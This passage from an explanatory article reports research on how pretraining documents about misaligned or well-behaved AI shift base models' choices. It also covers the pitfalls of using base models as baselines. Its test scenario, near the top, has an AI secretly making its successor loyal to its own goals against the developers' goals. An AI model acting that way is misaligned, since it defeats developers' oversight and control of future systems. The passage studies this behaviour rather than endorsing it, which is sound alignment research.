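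They then told each base model that it was an AI assistant and had it choose between two actions. In one question, an AI designing its successor could either make the successor follow the developers' goals or secretly make it loyal to the AI's own goals. The researchers counted the second kind of choice as misaligned. The table shows how often each base model made misaligned choices, for questions that the added documents covered and for a separate set they did not cover.

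| Training text about AI | Questions covered by added documents | Separate questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web data | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about misaligned AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

Documents about well-behaved AI had by far the largest effect, including on questions they didn't cover. The evidence that negative stories cause harm is weaker, because adding them made no difference on those questions. Removing text about AI reduced misaligned choices, but the filter removed neutral discussion along with negative stories, so the result doesn't show which mattered.

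Tice and colleagues also tried adding about 500 million tokens of the artificial documents only in mid-training, or only in a final stage that made up 1% of training. Both changed the base models' choices more than spreading about ten times as many tokens throughout training. This supports the idea that data seen late in training influences a model more than its share of the corpus suggests.

Part of the effect lasted through post-training. When instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on positive documents made misaligned choices 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model trained on ordinary web data. The model trained on negative documents also did better than the ordinary one. This resembles the earlier result of Li and colleagues, in which models trained on more 4chan posts were easier to make polite afterwards.

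The questions offered only two answers, so they show which action a model predicts for an AI assistant but not what it would do in a long task. The researchers had included a billion tokens of multiple-choice questions in mid-training to prepare the base models for this format. They trained each version only once because of the cost, so some of the smaller differences may be due to chance.

### Using a base model as a baseline

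Researchers often compare a base model with its post-trained version to see what post-training changed. If mid-training already included instructions and conversations, the comparison leaves out their effect and can make post-training look less important than it is.

Researchers can also make the opposite mistake and assume that later training taught a behavior the base model already had. They had credited reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct answers, with teaching DeepSeek's models to stop and correct themselves. But Liu and colleagues found that DeepSeek-V3-Base already wrote phrases such as "Wait, I'm overthinking" before that training. OLMo 3's base model could plausibly write similar phrases, since its mid-training data contained 8.3 billion tokens of step-by-step reasoning.

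One alternative is to use an older model. *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025) treats OpenAI's davinci-002 as a relatively clean example because newer base models may have learned from other models' output. But OpenAI hasn't published the model's training data, so outsiders can't check how clean the data is. An older model also differs from a new one in size, data and training method.

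Models with public checkpoints (copies saved at different points in training) allow a better comparison. The Allen Institute for AI has released OLMo 3 checkpoints from before and after mid-training. Sampling many replies to the same greeting from both, with the same decoding settings, would show how mid-training changed the replies. The earlier checkpoint is an imperfect baseline, because a classifier trained partly on chatbot conversations helped select its web pages, and those pages may include chatbot text. Pythia has less of this problem because its training data, the Pile, dates from before ChatGPT.
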